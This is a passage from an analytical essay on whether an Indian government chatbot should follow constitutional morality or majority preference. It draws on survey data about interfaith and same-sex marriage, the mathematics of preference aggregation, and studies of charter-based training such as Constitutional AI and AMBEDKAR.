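The method works less well for the temple question. A devotee who has to choose without knowing her own religion must set aside what she thinks matters most, and she could reasonably object that this decides the question against her in advance.

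In another essay, Gabriel goes beyond process and argues that where norms of justice apply to an AI system, it must also support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off. Under this view, which is close to Dworkin's, a ministry could not defend a degrading answer by pointing to a faultless consultation.

### How far a model resembles a judge

Whoever writes the charter, the model has to apply it. Caputo (2025) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that models do this much as judges do. A judge extends patterns from past cases to a new one, and a model does the same with its training data, which serves as precedent, while its answer is a kind of holding. When several answers fit the precedents equally well, judges turn to principles such as justice, and developers try to give models principles for the same purpose. Caputo therefore thinks that legal theory,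 including Dworkin's view that judges should interpret law in light of principle, can help with alignment.

The comparison is right about interpretation. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that in a substantial portion of preference data, the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer, so something else settles the choice. Razeghi adds that many of these choices appear only in a model's answers once it is in use, so an audit based on a different set of answers can miss them. A ministry that checked its charter and a stock of sample replies might not find out how its model interprets "equality".

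But judges have their power under conditions that a model doesn't meet.

Judges publish reasons for their decisions, and a model can too, but the model's stated reasons may not be what caused its answer. Schuster and Kilov want AI to resemble a wise judge, not a clever lawyer who finds a justification afterwards. Until developers can check whether the stated reasons caused the answer, a model should have less freedom to interpret than a judge has, which is a further reason to prefer a detailed charter.

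Judges also hear both sides. When a parent asks the model the marriage question, the daughter isn't there to say that she is 26 and has known the man for years. Nobody in the conversation will speak for her unless the developers have provided for it. This is a good reason to write the rights of absent people into the charter. It is also a reason for the model not to assume it has all the facts, since the parent may have left out, for example, evidence that the man is violent.

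It is less clear how much the lack of an appeal matters. A litigant who loses must obey or appeal, whereas a user can ignore the chatbot or ask a different one. Developers can also correct a bad answer much faster than a court can overrule a bad precedent. But someone has to notice the bad answer first, and a user may not realize that the advice is slanted, whereas a litigant knows when they have lost.

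A court's order binds the parties, though a top court's reasoning reaches further. A model binds nobody, which lowers the stakes of any one answer, but it may advise millions of people in private. Schuster and Kilov point out that human decisions vary with who makes them, while an AI system can favour the same group every time. If a village elder is prejudiced, people in the next village may still get better advice, but a prejudiced state-built model would advise both villages.

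Judges can also turn away questions that are not legal, but people will ask a model whether they *should* attend a wedding or forgive a brother. No court has authority over most such questions, which is another reason to give a model less authority than a judge.

A better comparison may be an official at a public help desk, who explains the rules, uses some discretion, answers to a minister and can't make new law. Schuster and Kilov designed their two requirements, democratic oversight and reasons that people can contest, with such officials in mind. A ministry that met these requirements could run a model without pretending that the model has the authority of a court or an electorate.

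### A model that states the law and takes no side

Some of these arguments weigh against having the model follow either constitutional morality or majority preference. Waldron's second step applies only where society needs a single answer, and he notes that society doesn't need one on transubstantiation or the meaning of *Hamlet*. India needs a single rule on whether two men may live together without going to prison, but not a shared view on whether they are doing wrong. Dworkin's condition about ethical convictions supports the same conclusion, since a ministry that tells millions of people what to think of their neighbours comes close to dictating those convictions.

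A state-built model could therefore describe the law and the disagreement, and leave the verdict to the user. Schuster and Kilov write that AI "must take sides", but they mean systems that make decisions, such as a self-driving car that will endanger someone whatever it does. A chatbot asked the couple question can be useful without giving a moral verdict. Its developers would still have to decide which questions count as contested, among other things.

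The developers would have to choose which views the model lists. Some Indians think a parent should accept the daughter's choice, some think the parent should argue against it, and a few think that family honour justifies violence. Hardly anyone would want a ministry's model to present violence as one respectable option among three, so the developers need a rule for leaving it out. They could list only the views that enough people hold, but then they would be relying on majority preference again and would have to choose which population to count. Or they could list only reasonable views, which Schuster and Kilov define as those that are coherent and compatible with basic liberal values, including respect for individual rights. That standard is very close to constitutional morality.

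They would also have to decide which facts the model asserts. A user asking the couple question may add that homosexuality is an illness. Medical bodies rejected that claim decades ago, and a model that listed it as one opinion among several would mislead people to seem fair. Other facts are harder to settle, because people dispute how old the Sabarimala custom is and how strictly the temple kept it, and the answers affect how reasonable each side looks. Even calling the practice a "custom", a "bar" or an "exclusion" favours one side.

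Even an accurate statement of the law is not neutral, because the law takes sides. Between December 2013 and September 2018, an accurate model would have told two men that sex between them was a crime. Today it would tell a parent that an adult daughter may marry whom she likes. This is acceptable because people need to know the law, but it means that the model inherits the Constitution's values wherever courts have enforced them.

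Requests for help are also a problem for a neutral model. It can help the parent write a letter explaining the family's objections, and it can help the daughter reply. But if the parent asks how to hide the daughter's passport until the wedding date has passed, the model has to refuse or assist, and describing the disagreement would do neither.

Checking such a model for bias would need a standard too. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025) argue in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* that calling an algorithm biased often makes a moral demand on other people as well as describing the algorithm, and so needs a justification they could accept. An auditor might complain that the model gives the temple's defenders and critics equal space even though most people support one side, or even though one side is asking for equal rights. These complaints rest on different ideas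 of fairness, and the auditor would have to defend whichever one she used.

The approach still seems a sensible default for questions about whether something is wrong, as long as rights limit which views the model presents as acceptable and which acts it will assist. A ministry could publish its rule for including views and its list of claims the model presents as fact, and Parliament could debate both. The rule for including views would probably cause the most argument. If a large majority in some district thought that parents may lock up a daughter to prevent a marriage, a rule based on numbers would include that view, while a rule based on rights would exclude it.

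## What Indians say in surveys, and what aggregation makes of it

Following majority preference requires reliable data on what people prefer, and India has such data on interreligious marriage. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviewed 29,999 adults face to face between November 2019 and March 2020. Pew reports in *Religious segregation* (2021) that 67 per cent said it was very important to stop women in their own community from marrying into another religion, and 65 per cent said the same about men.

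### Marriage outside the religion

Views on women marrying outside their religion vary widely by religion and region. Stopping such marriages was very important to 80 per cent of Muslims and 67 per cent of Hindus, but to only 46 per cent of Buddhists and 37 per cent of Christians. In the Central region, 96 per cent of Muslims and 82 per cent of Hindus said it was very important, while Muslims and Hindus in the South were much less likely to say so. College graduates were less likely to hold this view (54 per cent) than people without a degree (69 per cent). Men and women gave almost identical answers.

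These figures leave unclear whether respondents reject *Shafin Jahan*, the 2018 ruling on an adult's right to choose a partner, because the question does not mention the law or how marriages should be stopped. A mother who answers "very important" may mean that she would plead with her daughter, which the courts allow, or that she would lock the door, which they forbid. Pew also cites a 2004 survey by the Centre for the Study of Developing Societies (CSDS), a research institute in Delhi, in which a majority supported a ban on interreligious marriage. That conflicts much more clearly with the law, but the survey is more than twenty years old.

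Pew's chapter does not break this question down by age, but a CSDS survey covered about 6,122 Indians aged 15 to 34 in 19 states. Newslaundry's *CSDS survey suggests the youth is at odds with 'liberal values'* (2017) dates the survey to April and May 2016. According to The Hindu, 45 per cent of respondents opposed interreligious marriage, 28 per cent supported it and the remaining 27 per cent took neither side, so neither answer had a majority. Young people seem more relaxed about such marriages than Pew's adults, since opposing them is a weaker position than wanting to stop them, but the surveys differ too much to say by how much.

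### Gay relationships

The majority view on same-sex couples changes with the wording of the question. ThePrint's *Neither 'urban' nor 'elitist'* summarises a study by Lokniti, the survey programme at CSDS, which questioned about 24,000 people in 12 states. Pew Research Center's *Across Asia, views of same-sex marriage vary widely* covers interviews with 2,611 adults in spring 2023, a few months before the Supreme Court ruled in *Supriyo*. Pew asked different questions on the subject in 2024 and 2025. Its *Topline questionnaire* (2025) covers the 2024 survey, and *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2025 survey.

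| Year | Question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Should society accept same-sex relationships? | 19% yes, 55% no | ThePrint |
| 2023 | Do you favour or oppose letting gays and lesbians marry legally? | 53% favour, 43% oppose | Pew Research Center |
| 2024 | How would you feel if your child came out as gay or lesbian? | 16% comfortable, 56% uncomfortable, 9% neither, 19% no answer | Pew Research Center |
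| 2025 | Is homosexuality morally acceptable, unacceptable or not a moral issue? | 59% unacceptable | Evans and colleagues |

In 2023, 53 per cent of Indian adults favoured legal same-sex marriage, and two years later 59 per cent called homosexuality morally unacceptable. Opinion may have moved in between. But if both figures held at once, at least 12 per cent of adults would have to hold both views, because the figures add up to 112. The two views are consistent, since someone can think a relationship wrong and still think the State should register it.

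The 2018 figure of 55 per cent may not describe a national majority. Equaldex's *Same-sex relationships should be accepted* records that Lokniti sampled 22 constituencies in each of the 12 states. Mizoram has about a million people and Uttar Pradesh more than 200 million, so unless Lokniti corrected for this, the figure gives far too much weight to Mizoram, where 91 per cent rejected same-sex relationships. Rejection stood at 47 per cent among Hindus, 46 per cent among Sikhs, 57 per cent among Muslims and 78 per cent among Christians. Weighting those figures by each religion's share of the population in the 2011 census gives about 49 per cent. This correction is rough, because the Hindus in the sample were not typical of all Hindus, but it puts the majority in doubt.

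The survey also contradicts the government's 2023 claim to the Supreme Court that support for same-sex marriage is an urban elitist view. Acceptance of same-sex relationships was 19 per cent in both towns and villages, and the richest quarter of respondents rejected them slightly more often than the poorest. Acceptance was 36 per cent in Uttar Pradesh but only 19 per cent in Kerala, which is far more literate. Officials who trained a model on their own impression of ordinary Indians' views would probably have misjudged which groups are more accepting.

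The evidence on age is thin here too. Pew found younger adults more favourable to same-sex marriage in most of the 12 Asian places it compared, but its article gives no figure for young Indians.

### Where the majority departs from the courts

On same-sex marriage the public was more permissive than the judges. In spring 2023 most adults wanted gay couples to be able to marry, and in October the Supreme Court declined to order it. A model that followed majority preference would have supported same-sex marriage, while a model that followed the Court would have said that the Constitution leaves the matter to legislatures. (With 2,611 interviews the margin of error is at least two points, so supporters clearly outnumbered opponents but may not quite have been a majority.)

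The public is stricter than the law on private morality. In the 2025 survey, 76 per cent of Indians called drinking alcohol morally unacceptable and 65 per cent said the same of divorce. The courts have never required anyone to approve of divorce, so this is not strictly a conflict. The interviewers did not ask whether people would make an exception for a woman with a violent husband, but a model that repeated the majority's moral view could tell her that leaving him is wrong.

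Indians also agree on a lot. ThePrint's *8 in 10 Indians believe country belongs to people of all religions* reports a Lokniti survey from before the 2024 general election, in which 79 per cent thought India belongs equally to citizens of all religions and only 11 per cent thought it belongs to Hindus alone. Many of the 79 per cent presumably also want to stop interreligious marriages. They may picture equal communities that live side by side without mixing. A ministry that polled people on general principles would therefore get answers close to the Preamble, but it would get quite different answers if it asked about particular weddings.

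### Practice, law and advice

A survey can record what people do, what they want the law to be, or what they want a public model to say. A ministry could easily mistake one for another.

Pew found that 99 per cent of married Indians share their spouse's religion. A model trained on what people do would treat an interfaith wedding as almost unheard of. But some of those people would have married someone else if their families had let them, so the figure partly reflects what their parents wanted.

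The 2023 question about legal marriage measures what people want the law to be. It is weak evidence of their views on advice, since a father could want the State to register gay marriages and still hope his own son would choose differently.

None of the Indian surveys above included a question about what a government's model should tell a worried parent. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), from which Bhatia and colleagues took their test prompts, comes closest in method. For it, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models and rated the answers on a scale from terrible to perfect. It can't stand in for Indian opinion, because all the participants spoke English and only the British and American samples matched the census.

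Two of its findings should still worry a ministry that hopes to use an ordinary opinion poll. The qualities people said they wanted in a model were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring particular answers. People also disagreed about whether a model's values matter. They rated the importance of value alignment at 54 out of 100 on average, with a wide spread, while factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89.

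A ministry could survey Indians directly, reading out three replies to the worried parent and asking which one a government chatbot should give. Some people who want interfaith marriages stopped might still prefer the government to stay out of the family's argument.

### Preferences that people do not voice

In 2024, 19 per cent of Indians gave no answer to the question about a gay or lesbian child. Pew Research Center's *Many in middle-income countries are uncomfortable with hypothetically having a child who...* (2025) notes that Muslims and people with less education were less likely to answer, and that discomfort need not mean disapproval, since a parent may fear for the child's safety. Excluding the people who gave no answer raises the uncomfortable share from 56 to 69 per cent. Preference training excludes them automatically because it uses only the choices people make.

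Ghoshal, Brandao and Abu-Salma (2025) argue in *Value Alignment in the Global South* that entrenched hierarchies affect the ability of Dalits and Adivasis to work out and express what they value, and that conventional approaches to alignment do not deal with this adequately. Dalits belong to castes that other Hindus traditionally treated as untouchable, and Adivasis are India's tribal peoples. A Dalit farm worker might give an interviewer her landlord's opinion because his cousin is listening, or because she has come to share it after a lifetime of depending on the landlord. A larger sample would not help in either case.

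Ghoshal and colleagues propose eliciting values through culturally relevant scenarios, with marginalised communities participating meaningfully. They draw on Ambedkar, the economist Amartya Sen and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's "thick description", which records what an act means to the people involved. The results would be hard to express as percentages. Someone would also have to judge when a stated preference is not really a person's own, which is a dangerous power to give a ministry. But a ministry that takes every answer at face value gives extra weight to whoever already dominates the village.

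### How 60 per cent becomes 98 per cent

Suppose a ministry does collect people's choices between pairs of answers. To train a model on them, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score, or reward, *r*, and sets the probability that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* at

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

When the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and it rises towards 100 per cent as *a*'s reward increases relative to the other. Developers use the formula in reverse, finding the rewards that make the observed choices most likely.

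If 60 people in 100 prefer *a*, the formula fits best when P equals 0.6. The reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

The developers next adjust the model so that its answers get a high average reward, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) expresses this goal as the expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence, where λ is the regularisation weight and the KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to one.

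If both answers start out equally likely and λ is 0.1, the odds in favour of *a* become exp(0.405/0.1). That equals 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives the majority's answer about 98 per cent of the time. The same calculation for other splits and weights gives these rates:

| Split among the public | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
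| 55–45 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 67–33 | 67% | 80% | 99.9% |

At a weight (λ) of 1, the model reproduces the public's split exactly. At 0.1, its answers would favour same-sex marriage about 89 per cent of the time, although Pew found the public split 53 to 43. Real training is messier, but Liu and colleagues measured an exaggeration in the same direction. An engineer might choose λ simply to keep the model's writing fluent, but that choice would also determine how often the model gives a minority's answer.

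The exaggeration makes sense if disagreement is error. When 60 per cent of scorers notice a mistake in a sum and 40 per cent miss it, a model that gets the sum right 98 per cent of the time is a good result. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that everybody shares one set of rewards and treats departures from it as noise. But on the couple question, the 40 per cent hold a different view, so their answers are not noise.

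### The choice of candidate answers

With more than two answers, pooled preference training may not even favour the one that most people prefer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting score equal to the average share of comparisons that an answer wins. (The proof assumes unlimited data and that developers show every pair equally often.)

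Suppose the model could tell the worried parent to stop the marriage, to object but accept the daughter's decision, or to give a blessing. Of 100 people, 55 rank these answers in that order, from best to worst. The other 45 rank "object but accept" first, the blessing second, and stopping the marriage last.

"Stop the marriage" beats each of the other answers by 55 to 45, so it averages 55 per cent. "Object but accept" wins only 45 per cent of the time against "stop the marriage", but everyone prefers it to the blessing, so it averages 72.5 per cent. The trained model would therefore tell the parent to object but accept.

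Many people would welcome that result, since the compromise is nobody's last choice. But the blessing can win only if the developers include it among the candidate answers. Without it, "stop the marriage" wins by 55 to 45. So whoever writes the candidate answers can change the outcome even if everyone's opinions stay the same.

Scorers could change the result too. If the 55 pretended to like the compromise least, its average would fall to 45 per cent and "stop the marriage" would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that preference training gives scorers a reason to misreport like this. Scorers paid by the hour probably won't bother, but a party or religious organisation that got its members onto the panel might.

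### Strength of feeling

A Borda count also does not measure how much people care. NDTV reports that in Pew's 2023 survey 28 per cent strongly favoured same-sex marriage and 31 per cent strongly opposed it, so the supporters' lead came entirely from people with milder views. A gay couple who want to marry also have far more at stake than most respondents.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poor students, so training makes the chatbot say less about these grants. The majority gains slightly, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

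Gölz and colleagues measure this kind of loss as distortion, the average benefit that users could have had divided by the average benefit they get. They assume that each answer gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1, and use a number β for how reliably people's choices follow their benefits. With one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

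(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 2.5 when β is 5 and about 5 when β is 10. In the worst case with β at 10, users get about a fifth of the benefit they could have had.

To prove this, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority who get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. Everyone else gets nothing from the special answer and a tiny benefit from each of the others. The two groups are sized so that every comparison between answers comes out even, like a coin toss, and no amount of data can show which answer benefits the minority.

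Ordinary preference training can do worse than this limit. Its worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large, and can grow exponentially with β when the model has to stay close to its starting behaviour.

These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that Indian opinion on marriage looks like the example in the proof. The result also assumes that one person's benefit can be compared with another's and that the average benefit is what matters. Dworkin would reject the second assumption, since a right is supposed to protect someone even when the average would be higher without it. But the result undermines the claim that enough preference data will show what is best for the public.

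### Majorities that go in a circle

Sometimes no answer has majority support against all the others. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described the problem in 1785. Suppose that a woman of 30 asks whether to visit Sabarimala, that the model can answer "go", "wait for the ruling" or "keep the custom", and that the public divides like this (the numbers are invented):

| Share of the public | Best | Middle | Worst |
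|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Go | Wait | Keep the custom |
| 35% | Wait | Keep the custom | Go |
| 25% | Keep the custom | Go | Wait |

"Go" beats "wait" by 65 to 35, "wait" beats "keep the custom" by 75 to 25, and "keep the custom" beats "go" by 60 to 40. Whatever the model answers, a majority would have preferred something else. None of the three groups is unreasonable. The 25 per cent, for example, may be devotees who want the custom kept but would rather lose than face years of uncertainty.

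A developer can still get an answer by choosing a rule. If the most popular first choice wins, the model answers "go". Pooled preference training would favour "wait", because it has the highest Borda count, at 55 per cent against 52.5 per cent for "go" and 42.5 per cent for "keep the custom". Yet 65 per cent of people prefer "go" to "wait".

### Preferences about other people's lives

Amartya Sen, whose work Ghoshal and colleagues draw on, proved in 1970 that no rule for combining preferences can always respect both unanimous agreement and even a very small private sphere for each person.

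Two hypothetical brothers, Ravi and Arun, have one spare invitation to a cousin's interfaith wedding. Ravi disapproves of the match and would like nobody to use the invitation, but he would rather go himself than let the impressionable Arun go. Arun would most like Ravi to go, because it might soften his disapproval. Arun's second choice is to go himself, and his last is for nobody to go.

If each brother decides for himself whether to attend, leaving the invitation unused is better than sending Ravi, and sending Arun is better than leaving it unused. But both brothers would rather send Ravi than Arun. Every option therefore loses to another, just as the answers about the temple do.

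The trouble comes from what each brother wants the *other* to do. Pew's marriage question collects preferences of this kind, because it asks people about other people's marriages. One solution is to leave such preferences out of the count, as Dworkin suggested in his work on rights. The count would then include the daughter's wish to marry but not her neighbours' wish to stop her. This seems right, but a ministry that did it would be using a right to decide which preferences matter, and on the marriage question that is most of the way to constitutional morality.

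### Lotteries, shares and separate answers

Other rules avoid some of these problems but have drawbacks of their own. Under a proportional rule, the model gives each answer as often as people support it. In the temple example, it would give the answer "go" to 40 per cent of the women who asked, "wait" to 35 per cent and "keep the custom" to 25 per cent. Every group's view is represented, but the advice a woman gets depends on chance. The rule also does not exclude harmful answers. If 3 per cent of the public approved of violence against daughters who marry out, the model would recommend it to 3 in every 100 parents who asked.

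A developer could instead have a single answer give each view space in proportion to its share. Everyone would then read the same text, though it would still include the view of the 3 per cent.

A maximal lottery chooses an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no fixed answer would beat the lottery on average in head-to-head comparisons. For the temple question, it gives "go" 50 per cent of the time, "keep the custom" 30 per cent and "wait" 20 per cent. "Wait", the winner under a Borda count, is thus the least likely answer under the lottery.

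Gölz and colleagues show that maximal lotteries, and a training method built on them called Nash learning from human feedback, achieve the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. But because the answer is drawn at random, two women with the same question could get opposite advice, and either could keep asking until she got the answer she wanted. A court that decided cases this way would violate equality before the law. The ministry could draw the lottery once and give everyone the same answer, but it would struggle to explain to the losing side why a random draw should settle the matter.

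A model could also give different groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method that meets the best possible distortion limit for every listed group at once, even when the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone got the same lottery.

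This method works well for coffee. To use it on the marriage question, a public model would have to know each parent's religion, and might then give Muslim parents stricter advice than Christian parents. That advice would harm the daughters, but the method measures only the parents' satisfaction. It would also be hard to defend under Article 15's ban on religious discrimination.

The method Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is easier to combine with a model that describes disagreement. It learns a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score, and a wide range suggests that people may be judging by different standards. They tested it on a dataset that mixed ratings of answers' helpfulness with ratings of their harmlessness, and it detected the conflict without labels showing which ratings were which. A ministry could use it to find contested questions, though someone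 would still have to decide how wide a range counts as contested.

### Population, question and rule

"Majority preference" can therefore refer to several different targets. To pick one, a ministry has to choose the population, the question and the rule for combining the answers. It also has to settle smaller matters, such as how to treat non-respondents and how large to make λ.

Once the ministry has chosen its data and aggregation rule, majority preference is easier to specify than constitutional morality. Two statisticians applying the same rule to the same data should get the same result, while two constitutional lawyers might disagree about what constitutional morality requires. The ministry could also publish its choices so that critics can repeat the calculation.

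But the choices can matter more than the opinions. On the couple question, a ministry could poll Uttar Pradesh or Mizoram, and could ask about the law or about morality. Another poll can't settle these choices, because it would need its own population, question and rule. Pew and Lokniti have published their results, so the officials choosing would already have a good idea of which answer each choice would produce.

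## What happens when models are trained on principles or on public input

A ministry that chose a list of rights, or a survey and a way of counting the answers, would still have to train a model on it, and the model might not learn what the ministry intended. Researchers have tested this in several experiments since 2022. Most used charters, including some based on public input, because a charter is much easier to read and change than tens of thousands of individual choices.

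### How charter training works

Charter training began with Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would help with almost anything, and set out to make it less harmful using short written principles. In the first stage, the model corrects its own answers:

1. The developers give the model a request that is likely to draw a harmful answer, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model answers it.
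2. They pick a principle at random from the charter and ask the model to criticise its answer in the light of that principle.
3. They ask the model to rewrite the answer to meet the criticism, then repeat the process with another random principle. Bai and colleagues did four rounds for each of 182,831 requests.
4. They train a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

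In the second stage, a model takes over the job of the human scorers:

5. The newly trained model writes two answers to each request.
6. A judging model reads the request, both answers and one randomly chosen principle, and gives a probability that each answer is the better one.
7. The developers train a reward model on these judgments, together with 135,296 human choices about which answers were more helpful.
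8. They train the main model to write answers that get a high reward.

Charter training still used human preferences to decide what counted as helpful, and the charter replaced only people's choices about harm. At any given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers found the charter-trained models less harmful than models trained on human choices about harm. With too much training, though, the charter-trained models became preachy or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

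The judging model is given one principle at a time, so nothing in the procedure weighs principles against each other. Suppose a charter had seven principles about women's equality and three about a temple's autonomy. If the judging model compared an answer that favoured women's entry to Sabarimala with one that favoured the temple's custom, it would probably choose entry about 70 per cent of the time. The reward model would learn from these choices as if they were a 70–30 vote. A drafter who stated equality in seven different ways would therefore have settled, quite possibly without meaning to, the conflict between equality and religious autonomy that divided Justice Malhotra from her colleagues.

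Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their principles ad hoc for research, and say that a larger group of stakeholders should rework them. They found that using more principles made almost no difference to how harmless the rewritten answers were, perhaps because the model had already learned what most people mean by harm. The wording seems much more likely to matter on the temple question, where people disagree about what the harm is.

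### AMBEDKAR and Articles 14 to 17

*AMBEDKAR* (Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues, 2025) used the text of India's Constitution itself. Its system, named after the chair of the drafting committee, works while a model is writing, without retraining that model. A small model proposes words and a larger one chooses among them. The researchers first trained the larger model on 10,000 questions and answers about Articles 14 to 17, which cover equality before the law, discrimination, equal opportunity in public employment and untouchability.

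At each step, the small model lists the words most likely to come next. The larger model then calculates how probable each of those words is in the original passage, and how probable it is in an altered passage where, for example, "violent" has become "peaceful". The system picks the word whose probability changes least, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For a word with probability *p* in the original and *q* in the altered passage, the formula comes to

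D = ½ p ln(p/m) + ½ q ln(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

The divergence is zero when *p* and *q* are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a sentence describes a "violent" suspect, and the next word could be "Muslim" or "local". With invented numbers, changing "violent" to "peaceful" lowers the probability of "Muslim" from 0.6 to 0.1, a divergence of about 0.10, but leaves "local" at 0.2, a divergence of zero. The system therefore writes "local".

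To test the system, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues collected sentences from Indian English-language news and removed the names of religions and castes. This gave them about 46,000 prompts covering 6 religions and 136 castes. They asked each model to rewrite a passage and fill the gap. The bias score is the percentage of gaps that the model filled with the group the journalist had named.

They report a cut in bias of up to 26.41 points. That figure is their average for religion when the two models came from different families. With two models from the same family the average cut was 17.68 points, and the cuts for caste were 15.06 and 23.06 points. (Their separate scores for each religion don't quite reproduce the headline figure. They average about 24 points for one of the mixed pairs and 13 for the other.)

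The word-choosing method, rather than the constitutional training, produced about three-quarters of the total drop in the religion score and about three-fifths of the drop in the caste score. When the researchers used the method with a larger model that had not been trained on the Articles, the religion score fell from 75 to 37. Adding the constitutional training brought it down to 24.

### What the bias score measures

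A model can get a high bias score just by knowing about India. One prompt has a blank for the kind of state, called Khalistan, that Punjab would soon become. OpenAI's GPT-4o filled the blank with "Sikh", which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues list as a biased answer. But Khalistan is the name of the state that Sikh separatists want, so any well-informed reader would give the same answer. GPT-4o also supplied "Hindu" in a sentence about mobs that attack people over beef, which is hardly a prejudiced guess either, since some Hindus consider cows sacred.

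Another prompt describes a bomb in a market and a suspect linked to extremist networks. GPT-4o wrote "Muslim", although nothing in the sentence identified the suspect's religion. This does look like a stereotype, but the score doesn't distinguish it from the Khalistan answer. Prejudice can even improve a model's score, because a wrong guess counts as zero bias. For example, a model would score better if it blamed Muslims for an attack that the newspaper had attributed to someone else.

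The larger models generally had higher bias scores than the smaller ones. They may be more prejudiced, but they have also learned more facts, and either raises the score. A fairer test would use sentences that give no clue to the group and count how often a model names each group, whether or not the answer is right.

Even a perfect score might not satisfy the Constitution. In one example, the prompt has a candidate from an unnamed group say that they feel discriminated against in an election. The small model on its own made the candidate a Dalit who faces discrimination. When the larger model chose the words, the speaker became a teacher who recognises that personal identity can influence public engagement "in various ways". This removed the complaint of discrimination along with the stereotype. A model that avoids naming Dalits when discussing discrimination could not easily explain why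 Article 17 exists.

A further difficulty is that Article 15(4) allows the State to make special provision for disadvantaged classes, including the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, and Article 16(4) allows it to reserve public jobs for under-represented backward classes. If a woman asks whether she can apply for a reserved post, the right answer depends on her caste. Treating every group identically is a contested reading of equality. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe the special provisions in their appendix, but the divergence formula does not account for them.

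Identical treatment is the right standard for some questions, and a ministry could test for it in a similar way. It could ask the marriage question about a Hindu daughter who wants to marry a Muslim, then about a Muslim daughter who wants to marry a Hindu. An adult daughter has the same right to choose in both cases, so a model that defended one more firmly than the other would not be treating them equally.

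### A charter from a thousand Americans

The public can also help write a charter. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults in 2023 what rules an AI chatbot should follow. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, except that it excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.

The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and propose their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants had to vote on 30 before adding any. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

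They scored statements on their support in two groups of participants, rather than keeping every statement with majority support. Software sorted the participants into the groups according to how they had voted. Each statement's score was the share of the first group who agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second group who agreed. If 90 per cent of the larger group and 30 per cent of the smaller one agreed, the score would be 0.27, even though more than two-thirds of all participants were in favour. The lowest-scoring statement in the final charter had a score of about 0.72, which is what 85 per cent support in each group would produce.

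This process protects minorities more than Caputo implies by calling it a kind of majority rule, because either group could block a statement that most participants wanted. But it protects only those minorities that the software picks out as a group. With two groups, a community that made up 3 per cent of the participants would be absorbed into one of them. In India, this could easily happen to gay people or to a small religious denomination. The ministry could define the groups itself, but it would then have to decide which communities deserve a veto.

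The researchers reworded the statements as instructions to choose one answer over another, and stopped at 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the charter Anthropic used for its Claude models. They then trained one model on each charter and kept everything else the same, including the data and the random seed. About half the ideas in the two charters overlapped. The public's charter put more weight on objectivity, balance and accessibility for people with disabilities.

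The two models were equally good at mathematics and general knowledge, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The raters slightly preferred the developer's model on harmlessness, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when a question leaves out the relevant facts. The difference was especially large for disability.

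For a government, the most interesting result is that the model trained on the public's charter matched Americans' political views slightly less well than the other model did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. That fits the participants' request for an impartial chatbot, which would not repeat the public's opinions.

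Americans seem to want a chatbot to be more impartial than they are themselves, and Indians might too. This is a reason not to train a public model on ordinary opinion polls.

The public's model was impartial without being evasive about facts. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists believe the landing was real, while the developer's model refused to answer.

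Huang and colleagues also found that the participants mostly agreed with each other, and suggest that public input could transcend partisan divides. I am cautious about this because people easily agree that a chatbot should be honest and respectful, just as most Indians agree that the country belongs equally to all religions. Disagreement comes when two principles conflict, and Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve all such conflicts. They also had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its charter.

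### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people to judge particular answers instead of proposing rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, including India, read prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. They had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

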